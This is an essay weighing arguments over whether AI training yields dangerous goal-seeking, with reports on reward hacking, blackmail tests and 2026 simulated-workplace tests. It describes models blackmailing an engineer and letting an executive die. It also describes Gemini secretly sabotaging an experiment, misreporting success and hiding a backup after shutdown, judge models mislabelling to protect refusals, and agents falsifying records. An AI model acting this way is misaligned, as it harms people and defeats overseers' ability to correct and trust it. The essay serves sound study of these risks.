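In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained with anything like current methods will acquire alien motives and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the book supports this claim with parables and analogies instead of experiments. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. But they think a theory about how training works should predict something about the systems that training has already produced. Every day, millions of people use AI in situations that never came up in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone.

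Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in an online appendix that Barnett and colleagues quote, that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. They argue that many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly character, and that most of them would end badly if the AI pursued them hard. Their evidence of alien drives includes Claude Opus 4's blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

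Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is rare and recognizably human, since Hitler was a person. They compare the argument about friendliness to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. This is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

Friendly conversation barely helps to tell whether an AI has dangerous goals, because an AI with such goals would also be friendly. Similarly, a poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring cookies, and people eat them because very few colleagues are poisoners. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how common dangerous goals are among the AIs that training could produce, and friendly conversation can't settle that.

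The charge of being untestable also applies to the claim that AI has human drives. People have committed almost every kind of harm, so nearly any misbehaviour by an AI will resemble something a person has done. A commenter on the essay added that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too, so an AI needn't have alien drives to be dangerous.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often count bad behaviour as evidence that it is hard but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. This is inconsistent with probability theory. Suppose somebody is 50% confident that alignment is hard, expects one new model in five to misbehave seriously, and would become 60% confident if one did. A well-behaved model must lower their confidence to 47.5%, because 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 47.5% = 50%. Each well-behaved model is weaker evidence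 than each misbehaving one, but well-behaved models are more common.

### Evolution and ice cream

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to have alien motives partly because evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison. Evolution could change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life. AI training is more like an upbringing, because it adjusts every connection in the network directly. A child raised in a culture where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

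Quintin Pope, who helped develop shard theory, made a similar argument in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. People like ice cream because eating it triggered reward in their brains, which made them seek it out again. Pope concluded that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions, but acknowledged that this isn't easy. Developers have to recognize bad actions, and an AI that has found a way to look good will sometimes be rewarded for it.

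### Counting possible goals

Another reason to expect dangerous goals is that there seem to be so many of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of this argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, one should expect an X. Carlsmith had applied it to scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. A sincerely helpful model needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them would give it a reason to behave well until training ends.

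*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies, as Turner did, that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that networks trained on addition can't solve new sums. Networks that fail in this way do exist, and in one experiment it cites, researchers deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids these networks, even though they were often very similar to the good networks it finds.

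One commenter answered that a proper counting argument gives simpler possibilities more weight, which makes networks' success at learning unsurprising. For example, let each rule a network could learn have a weight of 2^(−length in bits), as in AIXI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct rule for addition takes 20 bits and that 2^900 wrong rules fit the training examples but take 1,000 bits each. Together the wrong rules weigh 2^900 × 2^(−1,000) = 2^(−100), far less than the correct rule's 2^(−20).

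Whether schemers also lose depends on how long their description is. If sincere helpfulness takes 20 bits to describe and there are 1,000 possible scheming goals at 25 bits each, schemers outweigh it by about 31 to 1. If planning a deception adds another 20 bits to each schemer's description, sincere helpfulness outweighs them by more than 30,000 to 1. The commenter argued that these extra bits shouldn't count, because any AI powerful enough to be dangerous must already be able to plan and deceive. But they conceded that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its false story.

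Belrose and Pope also reject an assumption behind the count, that an AI has a distinct goal and a separate general ability to pursue whatever goal it is given. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the system considers enough plans, it will find one that exploits a quirk of the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It won't pick a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans, which gave it no tendency to score blackmail highly. A system can therefore search extensively for a high score without behaving like a maximizer in the outside world. This is less reassuring about agents rewarded for results in the outside world, because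 they can discover that blackmail works.

The essay concludes that the chance of scheming emerging by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less, but its arguments don't support an estimate that low. Refuting the counting argument removes a reason to believe that AIs will scheme, but it isn't evidence that they won't.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task. In a well-known early example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it circled, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. With language models, the usual example is code that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks for its users, so the behaviour isn't confined to training. They also mention a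 ChatGPT update that made the model excessively flattering. Flattery can work similarly if it wins users' approval without helping them.

A model can learn to cheat without wanting reward. Suppose it tries an honest solution 99% of the time and a cheat 1% of the time, and that honest solutions pass half the time while cheats always pass. If each round of training multiplies the odds of each approach by its success rate, the odds of cheating, which start at 1:99, double every round. After seven rounds they are 128:99, so the model cheats 56% of the time. The calculation uses only the starting odds and the success rates, so it requires no assumption about what the model wants.

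Reward hacking is therefore ambiguous evidence for the goal-maximizer model. It shows that training doesn't always produce what developers intended, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. But a habit of cheating in one way doesn't amount to pursuing a goal. Developers could check for a goal by hiding the tests. An agent that had only learned to copy expected answers should go back to writing honest code or fail, while one pursuing a passing grade should look for the hidden tests or try to alter the grader. Anthropic's deliberately trained reward seeker behaved more like the second.

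Barnett and colleagues accept that reward hacking is one of the more plausible risks of future AI, because current systems already do it. They deny that reward hacking supports a confident prediction of extinction.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI agents built on 16 models from several developers would harm people to protect their own goals or existence. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario, in which a model worked for a fictional company and could read the company's email. The model learned that the engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the 16 models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

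Anthropic said that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that agents in real use would usually have other options. The rates therefore don't measure how often agents blackmail people in practice. Models from different companies, with different training, nonetheless resorted to blackmail when they faced the same threat, as instrumental convergence predicts. But they had also learned from much of the same text, including the stories about AI that Kutasov and colleagues blamed for Claude's blackmail.

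Anthropic then tried to fix the problem. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do harm in very similar situations only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which people faced the ethical dilemmas and the AI only advised them, worked just as well. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on its evaluation for this kind of misbehaviour.

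Barnett and colleagues would recognize this as the normal way of making a technology safe, which is to release it, find problems and correct them. They say the same process made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it works only while an AI is too weak to resist. They argue that alignment methods must work before an AI could defeat everybody, because nobody would be able to correct a failure after that. Barnett and colleagues doubt the boundary will be so sharp. They expect AIs to spend a long time in a position like Microsoft's, too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world.

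Later work on the blackmail test gives some support to each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Its low blackmail rate was also partly due to recognizing the test. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with suspecting an evaluation, the rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below 96%, so the training had changed more than the model's ability to spot a test, but a developer who relied on the 0% result would have been overconfident.

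### Did the prompts supply the goal?

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* accused well-known speakers of leaving out how much researchers had told the models to do. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had described GPT-4 tricking a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out robots. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire somebody and had supplied the account and a false name. Geoffrey Hinton had said that a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. According to Quanta, the researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost", told it that nothing else mattered, and given it an email explaining how it might copy itself.

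The "at all cost" prompt came from tests by Apollo Research, a separate organization, not from Anthropic's blackmail tests. Hinton told the magazine that his remarks were based on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4. The quotation is therefore a fair criticism of how people retell the copying story, but it doesn't show that Anthropic gave its models the same instruction. A milder version of the criticism applies to Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues describe the scenarios as giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers who ran the original Claude Opus 4 test encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions.

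A test whose prompt supplies the goal can show what a model will do once it has a goal, but not that training gives models stable goals of their own. A model that copies itself to advance renewable energy has used self-preservation as a means, although working this out is less impressive if an email has just explained how to do it. Companies also give their agents goals in real use, and some companies will word them carelessly.

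The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the underlying argument misunderstands intelligence. She said that a person asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources to make sure that nobody can stop them. Her example shows that an intelligent agent can pursue a goal without behaving like a maximizer, but it doesn't explain what restrains people or whether AIs would have the same restraint. Mitchell also warned that a system with access to someone's bank account could do terrible damage even if it was only playing a role.

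### Agents that act on their own objections

Part of Quanta Magazine's criticism does not apply to several of the newest tests, because in them the model acted against its instructions. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six developers into simulated workplaces. An AI auditor played the coworkers and produced the emails and files, usually in 20 runs for each model.

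In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on an experiment that would remove another model's internal representations of its own states. Gemini found messages in which it had objected to this and the project leader had overruled it. It then replaced a file with zeros, so that the experiment would seem to run normally but change nothing, and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Most of the other 11 models sometimes interfered openly, but only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once.

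The researchers wrote the history in which Gemini had already objected, so the model may have been continuing a character they had started. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results, because they developed the scenario by trying it mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini. With only 20 runs, a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

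In another simulation, Gemini was instructed to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down, and nobody told it to survive at all costs. When the shutdown came, it copied its memory to a public website. The operator then told it to delete the copy, and it removed the visible request for help but kept a secret backup.

In a more controlled experiment, models acting as judges read conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance, and labelled each one "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was plainly "non-compliant". When told that developers would use conversations labelled "non-compliant" to train future models *not* to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When told that they would use those labelled "compliant" instead, it gave the wrong label 3% of the time. The conversations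 were the same in both cases, so the judge must have been responding to the consequences of its label.

This resembles the prediction that agents will protect their goals from change, and nobody had asked the judges to protect anything. But the judges didn't behave like determined maximizers. The Claude models mostly declined to label when given that option, although a wrong label would have done more to protect the refusals. Opus 4.8 still mislabelled 17% of the conversations. When the researchers instead defined "non-compliant" more strictly, it gave the correct label 92% of the time. An agent that cared above all about future models wouldn't change its behaviour so much because of a clearer definition. Models from other developers mislabelled far less often, but the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models tend to care about.

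Excessive obedience was also common. In a simulated fraud, a company founder asked an agent to alter records that showed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In some runs GPT-5.5 refused, and in at least one it warned the investors without telling the founder. A model with one stable goal should have acted more consistently, whether that goal was to obey the founder or to protect the investors.

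Lynch and colleagues also mention a case from real use. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack to pressure the volunteer into accepting it. The agent found a new means when its first was blocked, which fits the definition of goal-directed behaviour. But people who feel slighted online often do the same, so imitation explains the attack about equally well.

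### Why current models might be mild

Steven Byrnes agrees with Mitchell that people and current language models don't behave like ruthless planners, but expects that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) starts from the fact that an AI that can found companies or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random. It may find actions that work by imitating skilled people, in which case it copies their restraint along with their skill. Otherwise, Byrnes argues, it must have goals and search for whatever actions achieve them.

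Byrnes thinks language models are mild because they get nearly all their abilities from imitation. An AI that searches for outcomes tends to turn a harmless aim into a ruthless one. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and an AI that wants people to be happy may drug them. According to Byrnes, anyone who built reinforcement-learning agents in the 2010s will remember how readily the agents exploited such loopholes.

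Humans also learn from outcomes, but they feel other people's approval as a reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes argues that developers can't easily reproduce this. If a developer secretly rewards a robot whenever it seems to be following the rules, the robot will learn to want people to notice it following them, rather than to take pride in following them. Byrnes expects agents built on reinforcement learning to lack anything like approval reward unless programmers deliberately add it, which Byrnes says nobody knows how to do yet. Byrnes doesn't take a side on whether the milder habits that language models copied from people would survive if the models became more powerful, because he doesn't expect language models to become that powerful.

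Commenters on the 2026 essay objected that developers now use much more reinforcement learning, which might produce language models that pursue outcomes while keeping human-like goals. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. Humans in that position invented science and industry without outside help. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks this would have to depend on which ideas brought about desired outcomes. Byrnes argues that what the models had learned from human text would matter less and less over the centuries.

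Byrnes would be wrong if the AIs in the box had made great scientific progress and were still honest and considerate when it was opened. Nobody can run the full experiment, but developers could let a group of agents build on their own discoveries for several months, without new human text, and check regularly whether they had become more deceptive. It would also count against Byrnes if agents trained only on outcomes, without human examples or any built-in concern for approval, turned out to be considerate.

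If language models stay mild while they improve, however, Byrnes can defend the theory by saying that they still depend mostly on imitation. To test that defence, researchers would need a separate measure of how much a model gained from outcome-based training, such as the share of tasks it can do only after reinforcement learning. If that share rose from 10% to 60% over several generations of models while their rate of deception stayed the same, Byrnes would have to explain why so much learning from outcomes had not made them more ruthless.

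### How good do an AI's motives have to be?

Carlsmith takes a position between Byrnes and the empiricists. He thinks it quite plausible that AI systems have strange motives, and that these will lead to strange behaviour in some realistic situations. He doesn't think this makes disaster nearly certain, because an AI can be safe without wanting exactly what humans want, as long as it reliably refuses to deceive people, escape or seize power. Image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, such as misidentifying a picture someone has altered very slightly, but they can still be reliable enough to use.

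Carlsmith lists four things that affect whether an AI goes rogue: how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how much it wants the power it could gain, how much it fears failing, and how averse it is to the rogue act itself. Suppose an AI values its best legitimate option at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at −20, and a takeover has a 70% chance of success. Without any aversion, attempting a takeover is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, more than the legitimate option, so the AI attempts it. Any aversion worth more than 4 would stop it, so the AI's motives don't have to be exactly right to prevent the attempt.

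In this example, the AI maximizes expected utility whether or not it attempts a takeover, so Carlsmith's hope is compatible with the maximizer model's mathematics. But the necessary aversion grows as the AI becomes more capable, and would have to exceed 40 if success were certain. An AI might also find a harmful plan that its aversion didn't cover. Carlsmith acknowledges this risk, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange AIs smarter than humans to refuse power. He hopes that somewhat weaker AIs will be safe enough to help people find a better approach.

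Carlsmith also points out that models have so far deceived people or resisted shutdown to be helpful, to prevent harm, to finish a task or to play a recognizable character, and perhaps sometimes because they had come to value survival for itself. In his view, nobody has yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange long-term goal of its own. The 2026 tests fit this description, since both Gemini and the Claude judges acted on moral objections that a person might share.

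### Are the empiricists selected too?

There seems to be no study of how people come to hold the empiricist view, but all four mechanisms that might explain the maximizer model's popularity could apply to it too. Engineers, for example, might project their way of working, rather than their way of thinking, onto AI. They spend their careers finding and fixing faults, so those who enjoy that work may be quick to believe that it will succeed with AI. Someone from computer security, where an attacker needs only one fault, might find the same record much less reassuring.

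AI companies' staff may be self-selected, because people who are sure that these companies will kill everyone seldom apply to work at one. Agreement among staff is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small. Those who stay have salaries, and often shares, that depend on continued development. Barnett and colleagues run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, and they would have to give up a great deal if they came to agree with those critics. In Goldman's figures on cancer drugs, company-sponsored reports were much less likely to be unfavourable, which shows that financial interests can matter even in a field with plenty of experiments. When Carlsmith published his essay, he disclosed that he was about to join Anthropic and said that the company had not reviewed it.

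However, working for an AI company doesn't lead everyone to offer reassurance. Anthropic's researchers published the blackmail results, and many of the worst results in the 2026 tests came from Anthropic's own models. Byrnes loosely associates Anthropic's staff with estimates of a 5% to 50% chance of extinction. Quanta Magazine suspects that companies benefit from frightening stories because they make their products seem powerful. Safety researchers also get more attention when a model commits blackmail than when it behaves well, and Lynch and colleagues say they searched for failures.

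Empiricists are also rewarded for measurable results, as Wentworth argued about the field in general. A team can test this year's models in a few months and report a percentage, but nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. Researchers who work this way will learn a lot about current AI and may come to assume that future AI will be similar, even if nobody has given them a reason to.

An experiment's result doesn't depend on the temperament of the person who ran it, and Lynch and colleagues have published their transcripts so others can check how they classified each run. Selection into the field has more influence on which scenarios people build and how far they generalize from the results. Empiricists and defenders of the maximizer model could reduce its influence on the choice of scenarios by designing them together and agreeing beforehand which results would count against each view.
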